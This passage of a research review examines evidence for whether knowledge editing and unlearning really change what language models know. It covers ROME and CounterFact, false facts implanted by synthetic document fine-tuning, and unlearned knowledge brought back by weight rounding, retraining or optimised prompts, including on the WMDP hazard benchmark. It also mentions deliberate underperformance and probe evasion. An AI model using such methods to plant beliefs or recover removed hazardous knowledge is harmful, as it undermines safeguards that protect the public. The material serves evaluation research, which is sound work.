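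| Loss on the fact tokens | Token probabilities | The model expects the right answer in this context | The model expects something else in this context | Guesses from names or common answers, clues in the text, memorised wording | The model expects a different phrasing or needs another cue |
| Rewording | Answers | The model can produce the fact in the wordings tried | At least one wording failed | Guesses that follow a rule, wordings that were in the training data | Unfamiliar names or question formats |
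| Multiple choice | Answers | The model can pick the right answer from these options | The model cannot pick it from these options | Lucky guesses, implausible wrong options | Trouble with the answer format |
| Elicitation | Answers, plus a way to change the weights for fine-tuning | The model has stored the fact, if controls rule out guesses, hints and new learning | The methods tried did not bring the fact out | Repeated guesses, hints, patterns learned in fine-tuning | Too little effort, deliberate underperformance |
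| Probing | Activations | A classifier can decode information about the fact | This probe did not find it in the layers examined | The probe learns the task itself or detects another feature | The information is elsewhere or too complex for the probe, or the model has learned to evade it |

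## Whether an edited model has learned the new fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model treats a chosen statement as true. Developers want to use it to correct outdated facts without retraining the model. Researchers often test it on false statements, because the model cannot already have learned those. Most definitions of knowledge exclude false statements, so the practical question is whether the edited model treats the new statement as it treats facts it learned in ordinary training.

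### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known editing methods first locate the part of the network that most affects an answer, then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, called ROME.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" located facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, by running GPT-2 XL three times on a sentence that should end in "Seattle". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. The third kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became more probable again, that activation helped to produce the answer. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single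 activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.

Much of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. ROME therefore treats one matrix of feed-forward weights, W, as a lookup table that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. It computes the key k* for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
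2. It searches for a value v* that minimises the average of −log P(Paris | random text + prompt), plus a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It replaces W with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Λ is chosen so that W′k* = v*, and C summarises keys from Wikipedia text so that the change disturbs other facts as little as possible.

The first quantity in step 2 is the total loss on the new answer. The method aims to make this loss low, so low loss after the edit mainly shows that the search succeeded. An edit that taught the model only to say "Paris" after "Space Needle" would also reach low loss, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a deeper change is close to 1.

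### The usual scores

Meng and colleagues used three scores that are still standard under these or similar names. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one in the sentence used for the edit. Generalisation is the same percentage for reworded sentences. Specificity is how often the old answer remains more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other Seattle landmarks. The table gives results for 7,500 false statements from their dataset, CounterFact.

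| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The four methods have nearly the same efficacy scores. The other two scores, which depend on sentences outside the edit, differ widely and support ROME. But all three scores compare only the probabilities of the new and old answers, so an edit that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 and "Seattle" 0.01 counts as a success. ROME usually did much better than that, since on reworded sentences the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points.

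Researchers still use such comparisons. *EngramEdit* (2026) scores edits on CounterFact in the same way, using the average log-probability per token and teacher forcing.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much easy test conditions inflate the scores. They asked three models 19,249 ordinary trivia and search questions, then used six editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. Under the usual test conditions, including teacher forcing, about 96 per cent of the edits succeeded on average. When the models wrote their own answers and another language model marked them, only 39 per cent did.

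To find out why, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. MEMIT extends ROME to many edits, and WISE stores edits in an added memory.

| Condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question worded as in the edit, true answer prefix supplied | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
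| Task instructions added | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| No credit for partly matching answers | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by between 8 and 25 points. Without the task instructions, it lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points, so the size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Letting the models generate text until they stopped on their own lowered scores more, because the earlier tests had cut each answer to the length of the correct one and hidden any text after that point.

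Some of those later errors are weak evidence of whether the model learned the fact. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but kept repeating it. The figure of 39 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how useful single edits are, but it probably understates how often they made the new answer available. Repeated editing was much less successful, with an average success rate of about 9 per cent after 1,000 edits in a row.

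Reasoning can also override an edit. *CRANE* (2026) gives the example of an image-reasoning model edited to identify a photograph of a university library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. With teacher forcing, the model predicted the new answer almost perfectly. When it reasoned freely, it recognised the library and explicitly rejected the new answer.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new

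Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three recent methods, then offered the model the old and new answers as options. They also measured how far the new answer's log-probability exceeded the old one's.

| Method | Correct with teacher forcing | Correct when writing freely | Average lead of new answer | Chose new answer |
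|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | not given | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 14.40 nats | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 8.17 nats | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 2.95 nats | 37.3% |

A lead of 8.17 nats means RLEdit typically made the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. Yet the model chose the new answer only 8 points more often than before the edits. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, did far better, although the two methods had almost equal scores with teacher forcing.

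Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit changed what the model writes without changing what it has stored. The 1,000 edits may instead have damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit steadily lowered scores on general benchmarks, so editing can cause this kind of damage. Asking multiple-choice questions about unedited facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

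### Negated statements and true-or-false questions

The actress Danielle Darrieux was French, and one CounterFact edit is meant to make a model give her mother tongue as English. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that edited models complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but also answer "English" when the prompt ends in "is not". They argue that the edits create a shortcut from the name to the answer that bypasses the words in between.

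They tested nine methods that locate and edit facts, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of results show how often the model wrote exactly the answer used in the edit.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Accepted new statement as true |
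|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% | 46–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% | 60–71% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% | 46–66% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% | 16–34% |

Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on every dataset when they add "not", but the figures for Wiki-CounterFact do not fit this. The edited model rarely wrote the new answer after "not", but it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 76 to 81 per cent of cases. The result therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the answers the model writes or compares losses.

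The study also did not test unedited models on negated sentences, so it lacks an important baseline. Unedited models often ignore "not" too. Yoon and colleagues found that an unedited model of similar size, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, repeated its original answer when the question was negated in 57 per cent of cases for one set of facts and 87 per cent for another. These rates are close to those for edited facts in three of Liu and colleagues' datasets. The comparison is rough because Yoon and colleagues used different facts, and tested questions instead of unfinished sentences. Still, a model that outputs "English" after "is not" may be handling the edited fact much as it handles any other.

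The results for negated edits are harder to dismiss. After training on the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, models usually gave English as her mother tongue. The editing methods make this likely because they change what the network computes at "Darrieux", which comes before "is" or "is not", so the key is identical for both sentences. Only the search for a new value takes "not" into account, and it can succeed by making "English" more probable in general. An edit can therefore achieve low loss on a sentence and leave a model that outputs the opposite claim.

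Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. They treat the lower scores on this test as further evidence of shortcuts. However, they left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, so it had originally rejected most of the remaining statements. On three of the datasets, most methods got Llama to accept more than half of the remaining statements, even though the edits had not used the true-or-false format. This is moderately good evidence that the edits changed more than a link between two words. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did much worse, accepting only 27 to 37 per cent on CounterFact.

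### Consequences of the new fact

Under the related-facts definition of knowledge, a model that has learned a new fact should also change its answers about what follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit carries over to logical consequences, to facts reached in two steps and to other names for the subject, and whether it leaves alone the facts that should stay the same. Editing methods often failed these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

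RippleEdits tests the consequences of an edit only if the model first reproduces the edit correctly. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed that check, depending on the conditions. A method that reproduces only the easiest edits could therefore score higher than one that reproduces nearly all of them.

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that take several steps. If an edit gives a country a new head of state, a two-step question might ask where that country's head of state was born. On real changes of this kind, GPT-J recalled the edits almost perfectly after every editing method tested except fine-tuning, but the edited models did much worse on the multi-step questions than before the edits. Having them write out their reasoning helped considerably. This suggests that they had stored the new facts in a form they could recall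 but not easily use without stating them first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests each step separately as well as the whole question, to check that a model also has the second fact.

### Training on documents about the fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared AlphaEdit with synthetic document fine-tuning and with a persuasive prompt that told the model the false fact. For the fine-tuning, they described a world in which a false statement is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model then wrote textbooks, news articles, academic papers and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

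They chose 24 false facts that ranged from plausible news to obvious errors, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact, they asked it for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on the documents usually acted on the false facts in such tasks, except for the most implausible ones. So did models given the prompt. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without changing the others.

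Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against it over four turns. The models given a prompt often abandoned the false fact, while those trained on documents mostly defended it. Models defended implausible facts less reliably. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

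Probes gave similar results. Standard truth probes classified most of the facts implanted by documents as true and the original facts as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues searched for any linear probe that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found none that could detect the most plausible falsehoods, but most of the others were detectable. They point out that detection does not prove the model disbelieves a falsehood, since a probe may be responding to some peculiarity of the synthetic documents.

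Like ROME, this method works by lowering loss, but on whole documents, so the difference between the two must come from what the model had to predict. Training on varied documents worked better than training on rewordings of the same description, which fits the earlier results with one and five biographies per person.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely fair, because AlphaEdit is designed for single-sentence facts and Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into short statements for it. The 40,000 documents also spelled out some of the fact's consequences, so a model trained on them could have answered some of the related questions from the documents alone. Results on the tasks least like the documents, such as writing software, are better evidence that the model had connected the false fact with its other knowledge.

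### Replies from defenders of editing

Some poor results may reflect how researchers applied a method. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's reputation as a weak editing method to unsuitable implementations. It argues that fine-tuning becomes competitive when the model trains on all the edits repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the ranking of editing methods changes with the scoring method and the number of edits made at once. They also found that searching a model's output for the right words, a common way to score newer benchmarks, tends to count wrong answers as right.

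Another reply is that nobody has settled what a successful edit should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems, among them that many edits have unknown consequences and that language models may not have beliefs to edit. If Darrieux's mother tongue were English, she might have grown up in England, or in France with English parents. A test that accepts only one of these answers may penalise a model for reasonably giving the other. This weakens some tests of an edit's consequences, but accepting a statement in one wording and rejecting it in another is still a failure.

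Slocum and colleagues' results are the strongest reply, because they show that changing a model's weights can do more than make it recite a fact. The usual scores are still weak evidence that an edit has done so, since AlphaEdit does well on them and poorly on the deeper tests.

### What would count as good evidence

To show that an edit taught a model a fact, researchers need tests that the edit was not optimised to pass: open-ended questions in new wordings, tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, and challenges to the model's answer. They also need to compare the results with those of the same model before the edit, to see how much it could already do, and with its results on similar facts learned in ordinary training. If the model fails 70 per cent of negated questions about both edited and ordinary facts, those failures are no reason to think the edit was superficial. A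 gap between the two kinds of fact would be a reason, for example if the model used ordinary facts in 80 per cent of the tasks that depend on them but edited facts in only 20 per cent.

Learning the new fact is also separate from losing the old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT redirect the model's attention so it no longer retrieves the original fact, which stays in the weights. Blocking one small set of weights brought back original answers, including for edits that the researchers had not used to find that set.

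## Whether an unlearned model has lost the knowledge

Unlearning is harder to check than editing because it requires showing that the knowledge is gone, and a model can have high loss and give wrong answers even when the knowledge is only suppressed.

### The model that never saw the data

The usual standard is a comparison with another model. If the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, an unlearned model should match one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, state this formally. For every set B of possible final weights,

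P(unlearned weights fall in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights fall in B) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. Exact unlearning requires ε and δ to be zero, while approximate unlearning allows small values. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), evaluations use proxies that do not verify whether the information has left the model's internal representations.

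An unlearned model can meet this standard without having the highest possible loss. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about some invented authors but not others. Given the true preceding text, the model still correctly predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in answers about the authors left out of its training, presumably because many of those tokens repeat the question or follow from grammar.

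Unlearning can raise the loss on a fact so much that the loss reveals the fact. A model with no information about a person's birth date has a total loss of about 11.1 nats on each possible date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on the true date to 40 nats and leaves the loss on the other dates near 11. The true date is then the least probable, so anyone who can read the model's probabilities can identify it.

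Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that excludes this case. If Y is the answer to a question, an unlearning method has fully removed the information only when

I(weights after unlearning; Y) = 0.

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. A model that answers "1948" fails this test, and so does one that specifically avoids "1948".

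The two standards can conflict when a document in the retain set also contains the fact. A retrained model may then learn the fact, which is acceptable to someone who wants particular documents removed but not to someone who wants the fact itself gone.

### Training a model to have high loss

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the text to be unlearned (the forget set). High loss on that text afterwards is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because this training raises that loss directly and can do so by suppressing only one way of expressing the knowledge. Low loss after an edit is equally weak evidence that a model has learned something.

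Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that such methods specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. The probability taken from the true answer may go to a few alternatives or spread over many, or the model's predictions may get worse in general. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. A successor, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. Relative to gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

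2σ(βr),

where r is the change in the answer's log-probability, β is a constant and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. With β at 0.1, the strength starts at 1 and falls to about 0.013 once the answer has lost 50 nats.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model can pass the loss test and still give the answer. The training data included the sentence "The author's full name is Hina Ameen," about an invented geology author. After unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the model instead began its answer by repeating the details in the question, then gave the correct name. Kim and colleagues explain that such methods suppress only the tokens of the original answer, so the model can still produce the name after a different opening. The model that had not been trained on this author gave a plausible but wrong name, Anaya Jehangir.

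Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method comes with a guarantee, but only against exact repetition. It lowers the probability of each original token relative to its main competitors. If at least a share 1 − α of the T tokens in a passage each have a probability of at most ρ, then the probability of the whole passage is at most

ρ^((1−α)T),

with the exponent rounded up. For 20 tokens, with α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the limit is 0.5^18, or about 4 in a million. The model could still state the same fact in other words.

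### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Two benchmarks from 2024 let researchers compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the facts to be forgotten. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn the facts only from the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning a second model without the chosen authors for comparison takes little compute.

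Maini and colleagues argue that perplexity on the original answer gives an incomplete picture, since the same answer can take many forms. They use a truth ratio instead:

R = average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) / P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length).

If the reworded right answer has a length-adjusted probability of 0.4 and the five wrong ones average 0.1, R is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the right answer. The right answer is reworded because training on the original wording may have made that wording more probable.

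The benchmark's main score, Forget Quality, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the never-trained one. It is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference, which does not show that the models match. The value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with the 40 questions on 2 authors, but less than one in a million with the 400 questions on 20 authors. In Kim and colleagues' tests, NPO's score fell from 0.81 for 2 authors to zero for 20. Larger forget sets may be harder to unlearn, but the test is also stricter with more questions, so the score could have fallen even if NPO had worked equally well on both sets.

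Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their benchmark has separate scores for two abilities that loss on the text can confuse:

- Word-for-word recall: the model receives the opening of a passage and continues it, and the score is the overlap with the true continuation.
- Knowledge: the model answers questions about the text, and the score is the overlap with the right answers.

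A third score measures whether someone could tell from the model's loss that the text had been in its training data. Loss can reveal this by being too low, or by being abnormally high compared with loss on similar text the model never saw. Of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tested, most reduced both recall and knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage of this kind. Many also damaged the model's other abilities.

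### Rewording and rounding

TOFU includes reworded versions of its questions. When Kim and colleagues used them to test models that were meant to forget 10 authors, NPO's Forget Quality fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and SimNPO's from 0.04 to 0.00. Both scores were already low, and NPO's 0.24 had a standard deviation of 0.17 over only three runs, though Kim and colleagues call the drops sharp. All the methods also lost 0.10 to 0.14 on a score for knowledge that the models were supposed to keep, so rewording made the test harder in general. Forget Quality fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 for Kim and colleagues' own method, which intervenes at the layer where each answer first becomes readable.

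Reducing the precision of the weights is a different kind of test. Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, and Zhang and colleagues found that this can bring back knowledge that a model had apparently lost. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, explain why. With N bits, a weight can take only 2^N values, so the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N.

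Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can erase the changes made by unlearning, because a weight that has changed only slightly usually rounds to the same value as before. Mishra and Mehreen compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after unlearning by gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The average change to a weight was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165, but adjacent 4-bit values were about 0.268 apart. A change of average size therefore had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of moving a weight to a different rounded value. After rounding, more than 99.9 per cent of the weights were the same in both models.

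Simple rounding of a model's weights uses no information about the forgotten facts, so any that return must already have been in the weights. Mishra and Mehreen report that rounding can restore 80 per cent or more of the knowledge, but the effect depends on the unlearning method. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding left the average score of one method, NPO, unchanged at 0.24 and raised that of another, RMU, from 0.14 to 0.35. It lowered the score of their own method from 0.89 to 0.30, although 8-bit rounding did no harm.

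### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger tested for hidden knowledge by retraining unlearned models on some of the facts and testing them on the rest. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them with one of three methods. They then retrained it on 628 facts and asked multiple-choice questions about 157 others. If unlearning had only taught the model to withhold this kind of answer, retraining might reverse the habit for every fact. Their measure was

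recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. Even successful unlearning would leave a rate of about 26 per cent if the original model scored 98 per cent, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that benchmarks based on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from pre-training.

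They also tried their test on a model that they knew still contained hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent. This is good evidence that the test can detect hidden facts. It could still miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed.

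Later results have mostly been similar. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across studies, retraining on a small part of the data or on related data consistently restores a significant portion of the unlearned knowledge.

### Revealing or reteaching

If a model recovers knowledge after retraining, this counts against the unlearning method only if the retraining did not supply the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires the retraining data to contain no direct information about the test questions, but indirect information can be enough to raise a model's accuracy. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented writers. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly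 even though it had never seen the answers, so the invented biographies must contain patterns that help a model guess.

A prompt can carry information too. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier test in which a 100-token prompt, found by automated search, helped an unlearned model answer about 55 per cent of 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them. In a separate experiment, a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, which makes it more credible that the earlier prompt supplied some of the answers.

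The answer format also affects the result. With one such prompt, a model chose the right letter 53.9 per cent of the time but wrote the right answer only 26.3 per cent. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting the information a test can add and reporting results in several formats.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, set out controls for models that handle both images and text. They give a never-trained model exactly the same retraining as the unlearned one and keep the test questions out of the retraining data. They also track scores on matched questions about facts nobody tried to remove, to see whether the model simply got better at answering. If retraining raised the unlearned model's score on forgotten facts from 30 to 70 per cent, and the never-trained model's from 30 to 42, reteaching could account for about 12 points of the unlearned model's rise. The other 28 would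 suggest that the knowledge was already there.

They also tested how well 13 scores separate models that had learned the target facts from models that had not. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a model that had learned the facts above one that had not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparison of truth ratios with a never-trained model | 0.991 |
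| Probability of the right answer | 0.924 |
| Word overlap with the right answer (BLEU) | 0.910 |
| Truth ratio alone | 0.814 |
| Mean loss on the answer | 0.813 |
| Fill-in-the-blank questions | 0.626 |
| Classification questions | 0.604 |

Loss was a fairly good detector here, much better than the two kinds of short question. But these models had not been through unlearning, so nothing had artificially raised their loss. Getting the best score also requires a never-trained model, which developers of large models rarely have. The results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark.

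A damaged model can look like one that has forgotten. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, gradient ascent scored highest on tests of resistance to recovery, at 0.881. But the resulting model scored only 0.066 on other knowledge, down from 0.421 before unlearning, so it may have resisted recovery mainly because it could no longer answer most questions. Their combined score for forgetting also barely distinguished full knowledge from none, with 0.687 for the model before unlearning and 0.696 for the never-trained model.

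### Checking inside the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers can pass output-only checks without any unlearning. They propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models instead. They check which units respond to an image, how far its internal representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and whether it has become less similar to images with the same label. To pass, at least two of these must change more for the forget set than for matched images the model was meant to keep, and by more than chance would explain.

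The check was right 98.9 per cent of the time when the request was to remove a whole class of images, and 94.9 per cent of the time when it was to remove individual images. It needs both models' activations, the forget set, matched retained images and a reference set, but not weights, gradients or training logs. It also relies on the developer to supply genuine activations from the model under test.

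These accuracy figures do not measure how often the check detects leftover knowledge. Zhou and colleagues counted acceptance as correct whenever one of six unlearning methods had actually been run, even though four of them are approximate and may leave information behind. When they retrained a model with only three quarters of the requested images removed, the check still accepted it 84 per cent of the time for requests to remove a class and 65 per cent for requests to remove individual images. A pass is therefore good evidence that something specific to the forget set changed inside the model, but weaker evidence that the information is gone. Zhou and colleagues leave extending the check to generative models, including language models, for future work.

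### When suppression may be enough

Many uses of unlearning do not require removing the knowledge from the model's weights. Deeb and Roger concede that removal may be more than safety requires, since making information hard enough to access could be sufficient. They prefer removal because resistance to clever prompting is difficult to measure and easy to overestimate.

The case for suppression is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only prompt it. Outsiders cannot round the weights or, unless the company offers fine-tuning, retrain the model. If someone asks the company to stop its model from revealing her address, and the model no longer reveals it under any reasonable questioning, the company has met her request even if a trace of the address remains.

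Other privacy claims require more than suppression. Qian and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after unlearning can itself leak information about the deleted data. They also found that fine-tuning the unlearned model exposes more of that data than reducing its numerical precision does, so a company could bring the address back by routinely updating its own model. A refusal may even reveal that information has been suppressed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one unlearning method made the model say that the author's name was not provided, whereas a model never trained on the data guessed. Suppression offers much less protection when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then alter them.

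| Claim about the model | Does suppression support it? | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely reveals the information in ordinary use | Yes | Reworded questions that it answers freely |
| Prompts cannot bring the information out | Only for the kinds of prompt tried | Elicitation, with controls for added information |
| The information will stay hidden after compression or further training | Not by itself | Rounding and retraining |
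| Nobody can tell that the data was in the training set | No, and refusals or abnormally high loss can give it away | Comparison with a never-trained model |
| The weights no longer hold the information | No | Retraining on independent facts, which can refute the claim but cannot prove it |

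## Knowledge claims in evaluations of hazardous capabilities

Developers have a strong reason to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. It is hard to check whether they have succeeded, because a public test of the most dangerous knowledge would itself help an attacker. Researchers therefore test for related but less sensitive knowledge, or measure loss on a harmless subject, such as ordinary biology, as a proxy for a dangerous one. In either case, using the score to support a claim about danger also requires evidence that the result carries over to the dangerous knowledge.

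### What WMDP tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is part of it. They left out sensitive and export-controlled information, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

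Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a low score on the benchmark than from a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The conclusion from a low score still assumes that a model with the hazardous knowledge would also have the related knowledge the benchmark tests, and would show it on a multiple-choice test.

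A high score has a problem of its own, since a model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the answer.

### Right answers without the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They also gave three open models the four options without the question. The models picked the right option between 50 and 55 per cent of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8 per cent of the total. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179. The models were probably responding to the same features of the options.

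The models might instead have seen the test, WMDP, during training. This is unlikely for Llama 3.3 70B, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

Answer length may also reveal the correct option in some of the cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions after an attempt to undo unlearning. The correct option was the longest in 52 per cent of the 21 questions on which the attempt had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 14 per cent (one question) of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some knowledge that seems to return after unlearning may instead be a test-taking habit, such as choosing the longest option.

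However, answering correctly without seeing the question can still require knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three general benchmarks and read some of the models' written reasoning. Some of it was shallow. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the only object that did not belong in a kitchen, but failed once the researchers replaced the right answer with a kitchen appliance. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to work out the missing question. On a set of school science questions, the questions that models inferred matched the originals in meaning 83 per cent of the time when the models then chose the right option, and 9 per cent of the time when they chose a wrong one.

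A model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer, although this reasoning passed three standard checks. If Balepur and colleagues are right, some of the 405 biology questions do test knowledge, and a researcher who discards them all may lose evidence of hazard.

### Two repaired tests

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which was between 8 and 9 per cent of documents. The weak filter was the same for most of training, but in the last stage a classifier could let flagged documents back in.

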